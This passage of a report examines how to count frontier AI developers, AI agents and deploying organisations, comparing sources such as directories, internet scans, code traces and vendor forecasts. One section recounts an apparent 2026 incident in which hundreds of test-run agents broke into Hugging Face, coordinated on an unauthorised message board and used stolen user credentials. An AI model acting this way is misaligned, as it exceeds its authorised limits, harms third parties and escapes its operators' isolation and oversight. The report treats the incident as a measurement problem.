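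Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single open-source analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the paper leaves out consumer graphics chips and the legal obstacles to inspections, both of which could make detection harder.

Epoch AI's search for data centres gives some idea of how much outsiders can find today. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of one site by combining land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial images of cooling equipment. The facilities in Epoch AI's catalogue house about 15% of the world's AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI looked only for large sites it could verify from public sources, so a broader search should find more. But even a complete map of buildings wouldn't show which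 company was training a model in each one.

Other kinds of evidence can help identify the user. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. It also recommends following up satellite images, news reports and social media posts with inspections of suspect sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds whistleblowers and interviews. These methods have more chances to work when a project employs more people.

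*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install monitoring hardware in data centres and build a facility that all parties trust to run confidential checks. But the hardware only covers data centres that have it, so inspectors would still have to find the others.

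The most specific estimates come from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in huge data centres, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia would help find the rest. The missing 1.5% of 20 million chips would be 300,000, enough for nine simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each.

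The group also estimated how much of the world's AI compute a Chinese government project could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if the project started a year before the agreement. A reader quotes the result, 0.1% to 1.4% with 80% confidence, in the comments on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that both governments act competently. Of the 16 million chips running at the end of 2025, that would be 16,000 to 224,000 chips. The lower figure is enough for one run of 10^26 operations in about six months, and the upper one is enough for seven such runs at once in 90 days.

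These percentages are informed guesses. The post says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". The percentages also assume a future with inspections and shared records, so they aren't estimates of the share of chips that unknown developers hold today.

Critics of *AI 2040* argue that finding large sites may not be enough. One reader expects researchers to publish a far more efficient training method that would let a small site do what now takes a large one. Another points out that governments could probably run covert projects with more compute and knowledge than anyone else. The group replies that its plan deliberately slows the search for better algorithms. Algorithms can spread to a covert project but chips can't, so such a project should stay behind.

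The efficiency objection is serious for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous models. It matters less for a count of developers that use more than 10^26 operations, because that count should leave out a developer that needs only 10^24.

### Reporting what the list misses

A compiler who has found five developers should report "at least five" and list the unknowns separately. For companies that nobody has named, the compiler should explain which kinds the search could have found.

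A search that finds no unlisted developers is good evidence that none exist if such developers would probably leave traces. Suppose there are three, and each independently has an 80% chance of leaving a trace that the search would pick up. The chance of missing all three is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. If each has only a 10% chance, the chance of missing all three is 0.9^3, or 73%. A careful search that finds nobody is therefore strong evidence that no other company has raised billions and released a leading model, but only weak evidence that no other company is training models privately on rented chips.

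Epoch AI's work on chip smuggling shows how to estimate a hidden quantity when there is enough evidence. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reports that figure separately from its median estimate of 660,000 and gives a wide range around the median. Nobody has a comparable set of documented cases for unseen frontier developers, so there is no basis for a median estimate of their number.

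The compute ceiling can appear in a note but should not be used in the estimate. Averaging five known developers with a ceiling of 310 gives about 158, which no evidence supports. If a regulator needs figures for planning, the compiler can show what would change with zero, two or five unseen developers, and clearly label these as scenarios.

For the 10^26 threshold, the result could read:

As of late 2026, three corporate groups have almost certainly trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and two more probably have. Public evidence is inconclusive for at least ten other companies. The search covered announced models, leaderboards, safety commitments and estimates of chip use. It would have missed any company that trains privately on rented chips, and there is no sound basis for estimating how many such companies exist.

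## Deciding what counts as one AI agent

Developers can be counted as companies once it is clear who owns what, but AI agents have no equally obvious unit, because one product can run as thousands of copies at the same time and each copy can start more. The line between agents and ordinary chatbots or scripts is also unclear.

### From products to instances

Suppose an engineer has one account with a coding agent. She opens three sessions: one to fix a bug, one to update the documentation and one to write tests. In each session the agent starts five helpers and gives each a part of the job. There are then three lead agents and 15 helpers:

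3 + (3 × 5) = 18 agent instances

The table counts the same work in five ways.

| Unit | What adds one to the total | Count | Useful for questions about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | An agent that a company offers under its own name | 1 | Safety disclosure |
| Configuration | A customer's own set-up, with its instructions and permissions | 1 | What an agent may do inside one organisation |
| Account | An identity registered with the supplier or employer | 1 | Liability |
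| Session | A stretch of work that a user starts | 3 | How much people use agents |
| Instance | A running copy with its own task and context | 18 | Computing load and coordinated behaviour |

All 18 instances may run on one model, or on two if the product uses a cheaper model for the helpers. Counting models therefore does not show how many agents there are.

Instance counts need the most rules. A helper that only summarises a document in one step isn't an agent. If two of the five helpers in each session do only that, the engineer has 12 agents. If all 15 are agents and each starts two more, she has 48. The count also depends on the time period. If each session replaces its five helpers every half hour, no more than 18 instances run at once, but 243 run over an eight-hour day.

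Developers publish safety information about products, so the product is the right unit for counting how many agents have a published safety evaluation. Counting instances would let the most popular product dominate the result.

Configurations matter when customers decide what an agent may do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives the example of HubSpot Breeze, which lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. By default, Breeze requires a person to approve actions, but agents that start automatically can work without approval. Two customers of the same product can therefore have agents with very different amounts of freedom.

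Counting accounts works well for questions of liability because an account usually leads to a person or company that accepted the supplier's terms. The engineer is one account holder whether she runs 18 instances or 18,000. But questions about load and coordination require counting instances, because load depends on how many are running and coordination happens between them.

### Agents, chatbots and scripts

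A script follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent chooses at least some of its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* turns this difference into four tests, and a system must pass all of them:

- Autonomy: the system can do most of a task by itself, though it may still rely on the user for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: given a broad goal, it can reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.
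- Interaction with its environment: it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to related tasks.

A script that files every email with "invoice" in the subject line needs no supervision, but it doesn't count as an agent because it always does the same thing. A chatbot that drafts a reply to a supplier doesn't count if it can't send the reply or change any records. A system that reads the invoice, finds the original order, detects a wrong price, writes to the supplier and corrects the accounts would probably count, provided it can also handle related tasks.

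The Index requires at least level 2 autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Autonomy alone is not enough, because a nightly backup script runs without anyone watching and nobody would call it an AI agent.

One product can also have both agent and non-agent modes. Ordinary chat is at level 1, while a "deep research" mode in the same product can reach levels 3 to 5. The product qualifies as an agent even if most of its sessions don't, so counting all its users as agent users would give far too high a number.

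Workflow tools for businesses are harder to classify. A customer lays out a sequence of steps, which then runs whenever an email arrives or a database changes. Six of the platforms in the Index often operate at levels 3 to 5 once the customer deploys an agent. But if the AI only fills in one step of a fixed sequence, the result is closer to a script. A sensible rule is to count a workflow as an agent only if the AI can decide what happens next.

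### Choosing 30 products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, began with 95 candidates that its researchers found by querying language models. They compared these with other lists and consulted two experts on Chinese products. Thirty products met the criteria: 12 chat applications, five agents that mainly operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms for business workflows.

Besides the four tests of agency, a product had to pass one of three tests of impact. The first was having at least 10,000 online searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub if it was open source. The second was having a developer worth at least $1 billion. The third was having a developer on one of several lists of important AI companies, such as the members of the Frontier Model Forum.

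The product also had to be available to the public, usable without programming expertise, and suitable for general tasks. These conditions exclude internal company agents, limited previews, toolkits for programmers and specialist agents for work such as legal analysis. GitHub Copilot is excluded because it only helps with coding. Although Anthropic advertises Claude Code as a coding agent, it qualifies because it can do general tasks by writing and running code.

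To avoid duplicates, the researchers also combined a company's ready-made agents and its tool for building similar ones into one entry. They kept products separate if they had different audiences, such as a chat agent for consumers and an agent builder for businesses. Allowing only one entry per company would have produced fewer than 30 entries, because companies such as OpenAI and Google have several.

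The previous edition, from 2024, used broader criteria and included agents built by academic research groups. The newer edition covers fewer systems in more depth, with 45 pieces of information about each. The two totals therefore can't be used to tell whether the number of agents grew or shrank.

The impact tests also favour large companies. A little-used product qualifies if its developer is worth $1 billion, while a small developer's product needs public attention or a place on one of the lists. The Index is a useful catalogue of prominent agents, but its percentages don't describe agents in general.

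Its main finding is that developers disclose little about safety. The researchers looked for eight pieces of safety information about each product, 240 in all, and found nothing public for 135 of them. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products and no information about outside testing for 23. The paper's findings list four products with safety documents about the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Its case study of ChatGPT Agent gives the number as two, so this count needs a clearer rule.

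A company may have done testing without publishing any information about it. The researchers sought 30 responses and gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four responses contained substantive comments.

The results also give every product equal weight. Safety information was missing for 66% of the fields for business platforms, 44% for chat applications, and 56% overall, including browser agents. If chat applications account for most agent use, weighting by use would probably bring the overall figure closer to 44%.

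The Index also looked at whether people and websites can recognise an agent. For 21 products, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. Only seven products publish stable technical details that websites can use to identify them, and six look much like an ordinary Chrome browser to a website. A website owner who counted only the agents that identify themselves would miss many.

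Nearly all 30 products rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini family of models. A fault in one family could affect many products at once, so the 30 products are not 30 independent systems.

### Relabelled software

Vendors have a reason to call ordinary software an agent when customers want agents. In a June 2025 press release, the research firm Gartner called the relabelling of assistants, chatbots and automation software as agents "agent washing". It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were genuine. The release did not name the 130 or explain how Gartner had assessed them, so outsiders can't check the number. The estimate also counts vendors rather than products, and a vendor with one genuine agent may also sell several relabelled products.

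The complaint is plausible, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* can't show how common the practice is. It rejected 65 of its 95 candidates, and many of those may be real agents that were rejected for being too specialised, too obscure or not yet public. Comparing its 30 products with the more than 600 on AIAgentsList.com wouldn't be fair either, because that directory uses its own definition of "agentic".

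The catalogue could also include relabelled products, because the researchers relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the products behave. A better estimate would start with a random sample of products sold as agents. The tester would give each product a goal that takes at least three tool calls and check whether it could choose those calls itself.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

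In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Reports of the attack differed widely on how many agents took part.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to one "autonomous AI agent system". It reported more than 17,000 recorded events but did not count agents. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) referred to two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which still refers to "the agent" in the singular.

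*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described the attack as much larger than people had believed, with 700 agents "instead of one or two". Investigators had learned more by then, but the unit had also changed, because the newspaper's earlier report counted each model as one agent, while METR counted each run of a model separately.

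| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Company running the agents | 1 |
| Models known to have taken part | 2 |
| Agent runs launched in the tests | Tens of thousands |
| Agent runs that used the main message board | About 1,200 |
| Agent runs that joined the attack | About 700 |

The figure of 1,200 comes from transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of a single agent run. OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the text that marked messages on the main board. It found 1,074 runs of the unreleased model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol, or 1,196 in total. The search could also have matched agents that read the board without posting.

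Earlier in the investigation, METR had only about 285 transcripts, containing roughly 30% of the relevant activity. A count based on those alone would have missed most of the agents. To check the larger set, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They matched 93 to a specific action and another six to a likely agent or its script, leaving one unexplained. This is good evidence that the transcripts cover nearly all the messages, but weaker evidence about the number of agents, because an agent that posted once is much less likely to appear in such a sample than one that posted hundreds of times.

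The figure of 700 depends more on judgement. An AI classifier based on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly useful to the attack, such as searching for exposed passwords and access keys. Counting only agents that ran code on Hugging Face's servers would have given a smaller number. The investigators warn that the AI agents they used for analysis were often unreliable and made errors that took time to notice. OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the Washington Examiner reported that the company told the press METR's number was accurate.

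Reports of the incident should also make clear what each percentage measures. About 58% of the agents that used the board during the week joined the attack, but at the attack's height, more than 90% of the agents then active on the board were taking part. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 10% of the transcripts from the board and, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 5% of the agents in the attack. That would mean roughly 35 of its 122 runs joined, compared with 665 of the other model's 1,074. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, instead says GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the *activity*. If that is what the 5% measures, it can't be converted into a number of agents.

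Counting accounts would not have worked either. OpenAI explains in its technical report that many of its test runs shared a single login for the internal server where agents got software packages. The message board was on that server. At Hugging Face, agents used real users' login credentials. One agent found 14 in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The account names could therefore have led investigators to people who had nothing to do with the attack.

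It is accurate to say both that 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and that one company's system did. OpenAI launched every run on its own infrastructure for its own tests, so anyone asking who is responsible can treat the runs as one system. Explaining how the work was divided, or how many copies had to be stopped, requires counting the 700 agents separately.

The agents could also be treated as one system because they worked together. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But OpenAI had started the runs separately and meant to keep them isolated. A record of which agent started which would connect each of the engineer's helpers to its session, but it would have shown the 700 agents as unrelated. Anyone studying coordination therefore also needs to know which agents exchanged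 messages.

Even the number of instances depends on what makes an agent the same agent over time. Some runs lost recent work when their computing environment reset, and one agent later found messages on the board that it did not remember writing. METR counts this as one agent because it was one run. The philosopher John Locke tied personal identity to memory, and someone who applied his view to agents might count a new agent after such a reset, which would raise the total above 1,200. The same view could also lower the total. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a new run with the same task and a larger budget, and if inherited notes count as memory, those two runs might be one agent. METR's rule is more practical for measuring load or stopping an attack, because the operator can find a run in its logs and shut it down.

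## Measuring how many agents are in use

A company can use its own logs to count the agents it runs, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. But nobody has logs that cover every company and every personal computer, so wider counts rely on traces such as directory entries, accounts, downloads, open network ports and changes to public code. These traces are easier to count than agents, but one agent can leave many or none.

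### Directories

Anyone can compile a directory of agents by collecting entries from the public sites where developers publish software. Three compilers released totals in the first half of 2026. HOL's *State of AI Agents* (2026) reported 104,504 agents across 15 registries in March. Nerq's *State of AI Assets* (2026) reported 143,642 agents and tools the same month, and MeshKore's *The state of AI agents* (2026) reported about 65,000 agents in June. These are the compilers' own figures, and each compiler has a reason to report a large number because it runs a service built around its directory.

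Much of the difference comes from what they include. Nerq's total consists of 66,092 agents, 60,082 tools and 17,468 tool servers. HOL calls everything it lists an agent, including 16,510 entries from a directory of tool servers and 535 from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. MeshKore puts 21,365 of its agents in a category called "AI infrastructure". Even Nerq's 66,092 agents may include other things, since its list of the most trusted ones contains azure-devops-mcp, whose name suggests it is a tool server.

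Without tools and tool servers, Nerq's figure is almost the same as MeshKore's. This agreement is weak evidence because both compilers search GitHub, Hugging Face and the same two package libraries, and have probably found many of the same projects. Adding all three totals would give about 313,000 and count some projects two or three times. A project can also appear twice in one directory if its developer publishes it in two places and the compiler doesn't recognize the two listings as the same project.

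The directories list abandoned projects until somebody removes them, and none of the three totals is limited to agents still in use. The totals also understate the use of popular software. OpenClaw, for example, is one open-source project with tens of thousands of running copies visible on the internet. The directories therefore give a rough count of published agent software but little information about how much of it is running.

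### Accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post. It became famous in early 2026, when it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each.

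The site did not limit how fast anyone could register, so a short program could have created millions of accounts. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI system, so a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

The average of 88 accounts per owner may describe hardly any of the owners. If one owner had registered a million accounts, the rest would average about 29. Wiz also found 4,060 private conversations between agents. With two accounts per conversation, at most 8,120 accounts had used private messages, about 0.5% of the total. Many of the others may have posted in public, but the registration figure doesn't show how many.

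There may even be fewer agents than owners, because some owners may have written their posts themselves. A better count would start with accounts that had posted in the past week, group them by owner, and test a random sample for signs that a person was writing. HOL's directory lists only 14,436 agents from Moltbook, about 1% of the registrations Moltbook reports.

### Tool downloads

The UK AI Security Institute chose what to include in its study of 177,436 agent tools more carefully than the directories do. The tools come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. The researchers searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of such servers, and found 73,338 candidates. They removed duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred, then used a language model to reject entries that were only documentation or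 unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers.

To see which tools people used, the researchers collected monthly download counts from two package libraries, npm and PyPI. They could match download data to only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. According to the institute's summary of *How are AI agents used?*, downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million over a year. These must be monthly figures, because the paper's total for the whole period is 78 million.

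A download records that a tool was installed, whether or not an agent ever used it. A coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine every working day and installs the same server each time adds about 20 downloads a month. A company that installs the server once, on a machine that 100 agents share, adds one. Many other uses add no downloads, because the agent connects to a server that someone else hosts or gets its copy from a private library. The number of agents could therefore have risen by much more or much less than the 175-fold rise in downloads.

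*How are AI agents used?* uses the data for trends and proportions, which is more reasonable, though the data overrepresent programmers. Software and IT tools make up 90% of the downloads but about 80% of recorded uses on Smithery. The most useful results for a regulator are probably about particular kinds of tool. For example, the number of servers that let agents make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. A financial regulator can act on that without knowing how many agents exist.

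### Internet scans

Companies such as Censys and Shodan continually contact public internet addresses and record the responses. If a program serves a distinctive web page, a researcher can search these records for the page's title or icon and count the results. OpenClaw has a browser-based control page, so it is fairly easy to recognise.

Counts of exposed OpenClaw copies in early 2026 depended heavily on the method. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 on 31 January. Censys searched for control pages titled with either of OpenClaw's two earlier names, so it could miss copies that used the new one. Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives only 4,765, from a Shodan search. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. That total covers almost two weeks, so it can include copies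 that were never online at the same time.

The security company SecurityScorecard found 24,034 copies of OpenClaw by identifying them by page title, and later 40,214 by icon. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* describes the increase as growth during the investigation. Some of it may have been growth, but the researchers had also changed their method, so we can't tell from the two figures how much. The company also counted 28,663 internet addresses and 23,505 active control panels, so the reported total depends on what is counted.

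The counts differed much more in late March. According to Claw Times, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks checked Censys during an interview and found almost half a million copies, up from 230,000 a week earlier. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats the half-million figure. But CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 live copies on 31 March and that exposure had fallen since February.

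The lower figure is more credible because it counts only machines that responded that day and matched a detailed fingerprint of the software. A broad search can return old records and pages that only mention OpenClaw, though Maor's exact search isn't known. Later evidence also fits the lower figure. ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an Axios article, reports over 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels in October.

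The biggest gap in any scan is the software it can't reach. An assistant on a home computer behind a router is normally invisible from outside. The number of exposed copies depends partly on OpenClaw's default settings. Censys reports that OpenClaw accepts connections only from the same computer by default, while SecurityScorecard says it accepts them from any network. If Censys is right, most exposed copies are ones that somebody set up differently, and there is no good way to estimate the total number of copies from them.

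Scans work better when exposure is itself the problem. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced daily scans for 15 AI tools that can find and attack vulnerable systems with little human involvement. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the scans found about 4,200 exposed copies worldwide. A competent criminal would probably hide such a tool, so this is a count of careless installations, but it is still useful for warning the owners of those machines.

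### Web traffic

Websites and the companies that protect them can estimate what share of requests comes from bots. Axios reported that this share grew rapidly in 2025, but gave no percentage. Even an exact percentage would be a poor measure of the number of agents, because many bots are crawlers that copy pages for search engines or training data, and one agent comparing flights may send more requests than 100 people reading the news. Agent traffic can also grow without any increase in the number of agents if each one visits more pages.

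Identifying the sender is also difficult. A visitor's software normally sends a website its name, but that name can be false. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* describes scanners that use the names of AI companies' crawlers while searching for leaked passwords. A count based on these names would include attackers as AI crawlers and miss agents that look like ordinary browsers, as several products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* do.

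### Traces in public code

Software projects usually keep a history of saved changes, called commits. A coding agent may leave traces in this history by using its own account, adding a line to the commit message, or putting a tag after the developer's name. Its only trace may also be a configuration file in the project. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for all of these traces.

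Most adoption studies look only for agents' own accounts. In data up to autumn 2025, this method found 28,154 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code, which is 3.3% of the 850,157 that Khosravani and Mockus found when they also searched the commit messages.

The overlap between the two searches can be used to estimate roughly how many commits both missed. They had 21,971 commits in common, so the message search found 78% of the commits that the account search found. If it found the same share of all Claude Code commits, the true total would be about 1.08 million. This is capture–recapture again, and it has the same weakness, because neither search can find commits with no marker. The true total could therefore be much higher, and Khosravani and Mockus treat their figure as a minimum.

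Different agents also show up in different places. OpenAI's Codex appears mostly in pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to a project, and is almost absent from commits. Claude Code appears mostly in commits. A census of pull requests would miss 79% of the projects whose commits show Claude Code, while a census of commits would miss nearly every project that uses Codex. Neither source alone is therefore enough to rank the two agents.

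Some methods overcount AI-assisted work. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of GitHub projects, looks for signs of an agent in each pull request. If it finds any, it labels all the commits the pull request's author made there as AI-assisted, including those written by hand. A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found adoption more than twice as high in newer projects. It covers only projects with at least 10 stars, so that rate may not hold for the many with fewer.

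These figures describe projects or commits, so one agent that makes 500 commits adds as much to the total as 500 agents that make one each. Configuration files don't show that anyone used the agent. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude's files in 21,078 projects, and 63.6% of these also had commits showing that Claude had been used. The data are good evidence that coding agents have spread through open-source software, but they can't be converted into a number of agents. They also leave out private code, where most companies do their work.

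### Developers' own logs

Logs are the only one of these sources that can count agent instances directly, because the operator has to start each one. Anthropic has stated that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. This is a stock. To turn it into a flow, one also needs to know how long each agent runs:

agents running at once = agents started per hour × average length of a run in hours

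If the average run lasts half an hour, 30,000 agents running at once means 60,000 starts an hour, or 1.44 million a day. If it lasts five hours, the same 30,000 means 144,000 starts a day. A developer could truthfully publish either the number running at once or the number started each day, and a reader who compared one company's first figure with another's second could get their ranking badly wrong.

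The main limitation of the 30,000 figure is that it covers only one platform at one company. Outsiders also can't check it, and it depends on whether the helpers an agent starts count as separate agents and whether the company chose a typical moment or the busiest one. A regulator could get comparable figures by asking each large developer for its average and peak number of instances over the same month, with the same rule for counting helpers, but no such series exists yet.

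### Capacity estimates

A capacity estimate starts from the hardware and asks how many agents it could run:

agents at once = (chips used for agents × output per chip) ÷ output one agent needs

Output is measured in tokens. For illustration, we assume that a tenth of the 16 million H100-equivalents estimated earlier from Epoch AI's sales figures serve agents, that each generates 1,000 tokens a second across all the agents it serves, and that a working agent needs 50 tokens a second.

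(1.6 million × 1,000) ÷ 50 = 32 million agents

The answer moves in direct proportion to each input:

| Change to the example | Agents at once |
|---|---|
| None | 32 million |
| All chips serve agents, not a tenth | 320 million |
| A larger model cuts output to 100 tokens a second per chip | 3.2 million |
| An agent needs only 5 tokens a second | 320 million |
| All chips serve agents, and an agent needs only 5 tokens a second | 3.2 billion |

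Each of these inputs is defensible for some kind of agent, but the results range from 3.2 million to 3.2 billion. This is why Li and Bye's estimate is much higher for cheap models than for the best ones. A capacity estimate is useful only if it is reported with the model and the workload assumed for each agent.

The result also rises if agents are idle for part of the day. If each works a tenth of the time, and they take turns, the hardware in the first row could support 320 million agents, with 32 million working at any moment. An agent that only has to handle one email a week needs almost no hardware, so there is no firm limit on how many agents can exist.

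Capacity also does not show how many agents are running. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents would occupy 1,500 chips, about 0.1% of the company's estimated total at the end of 2025.

### The forecast of 1.3 billion agents

People often repeat the forecast that there will be 1.3 billion AI agents by 2028. ITPro's *Microsoft expects 1.3 billion AI agents to be in operation by 2028* and Carrier Management (2025) both attribute it to Microsoft, and the latter describes the figure as the number of agents "automating office work". But Microsoft (2025) credited the market research firm IDC when it used the figure to announce Agent 365, a product for managing agents. A footnote cites an IDC "Info Snapshot" from May 2025, which Microsoft sponsored.

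The figure is therefore a forecast that a seller of agent software paid for, not a count of existing agents. Sponsorship doesn't make the forecast wrong, but Microsoft's announcement gives neither a definition of an agent nor a method. The press reports left out IDC's role and made the forecast look like Microsoft's own.

IDC's newer forecast, *Agent Adoption* (December 2025), is clearer about what it counts. It projects more than 1 billion "actively deployed" agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) shows the four types in IDC's model: agents built into other applications, standalone agents, agents that customers configure with little or no programming, and bespoke agents made for one organisation.

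These figures imply about 25 million agents in 2025 and growth of roughly 2.5 times a year. At that rate, there would be about 400 million in 2028, less than a third of the 1.3 billion in the earlier forecast. The two forecasts may use different definitions, but anyone who quotes the older number should at least mention the newer one. The same growth rate gives about 63 million agents for 2026. Microsoft's registry alone held over 50 million entries in October 2026, so either IDC's forecast was too low or many entries in the registry would not count as active.

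IDC's other numbers are hard to reconcile with how real agents work. It expects the billion agents to perform 217 billion actions and consume 3.7 trillion tokens a day. That is 217 actions and 3,700 tokens per agent, or about 17 tokens per action. Seventeen tokens is roughly a dozen words, and an agent usually has to read much more than that before it acts. The token figure may partly count calls to software, since IDC gives the unit as "TeraTokens/Calls". If an agent needed only 3,700 tokens a day, the 1.6 million chips in the capacity example could already run 37 billion agents.

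### Agent identifiers and registries

Several researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers that other people and systems can check. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, such as a request to a bank, to show that an agent is involved and possibly which one. The identifier could come with an "agent card" with further information. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. A registry stores this kind of information in one place. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a directory where agents could look one another up and check digital certificates.

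If agents had identifiers, a bank could report how many different agents had asked to move money in a month and how many owners they had, instead of guessing from traffic. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that governments could use such statistics to see how much agents operate in high-risk settings. A registry that required owners to renew their entries could also drop dormant ones. The ANS design already records renewal dates.

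*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that an identifier could also link the actions of sub-agents, or helpers, to the agent that created them. The three lead agents and 15 helpers used by the engineer in the previous section would then appear as 18 instances in three groups. Researchers could decide whether to count instances or groups after collecting the data.

Identifiers for whole products or owners would be simpler to run but less informative. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for a tiered registration system modelled on corporate law. If it registered agents the way companies are registered, it would count legal responsibilities well but might not show how many copies were running. Microsoft's Agent 365 is an existing private registry. Microsoft recommends that businesses give every agent a unique ID, and the registry also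 lists agents that administrators choose to add. At launch, it did not yet find "shadow" agents, which employees run without permission.

One objection is that identifiers threaten privacy. A unique identifier that links each action to a user would let whoever holds the records see what that person's agents read, bought and wrote. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. A service could protect users better by giving each agent a different identifier at each website and publishing only totals, but an agent that visited ten websites would then count ten times in a combined total. To remove the duplicates accurately, someone must be able to link the records, so some loss of privacy is hard to avoid.

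Evasion is a bigger problem for counting agents by their identifiers. People who run harmful agents have the most reason to omit, steal or forge identifiers. If identifiers are free, someone can register a million of them, as Moltbook showed. Charging a fee or verifying the owner would prevent this, but would also discourage people who run a small agent at home. Websites that serve both people and agents can't refuse every visitor without an identifier, because most people don't have one. Extending identifiers to all software is probably infeasible, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

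Identifiers are therefore easiest to justify where one party can require them. *IDs for AI Systems* considers them most justified where agents make financial transactions or contact real people. A payment company could require an identifier for every transaction an agent makes and produce a useful count of the agents that comply. The count would miss an agent that logged in with its owner's password, because the records would show the owner instead.

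## Counting the organisations that deploy AI

Organisations are easier to count than agents, because statistical offices already keep lists of businesses and survey them regularly. Even so, three American surveys from late 2025 produced different adoption rates because they measured different things. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of workers worked for an employer that used AI. A regulator of deployers would need a different figure, because the legal definition of using AI differs from those in the surveys.

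### Deployers in law and AI users in surveys

Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer is any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The definition sets no minimum for the size of the organisation or how often it uses AI, so a plumber who writes quotes with a chatbot is a deployer. Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so the number of organisations with substantial duties under the Act is much smaller than the number that meet the definition.

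Colorado's 2024 AI law defined deployers more narrowly, as organisations doing business in the state that used a high-risk system. A system was high-risk if it played a substantial part in an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before deployers' duties took effect, so a count of Colorado's deployers should specify which version of the law it uses.

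Business surveys ask someone at each firm whether it uses AI, rather than applying a legal test. The answer depends on what that person knows about the firm and what they think counts as AI.

| Case | Deployer under the EU Act? | Likely survey answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bank runs an assistant that management approved | Yes | Yes |
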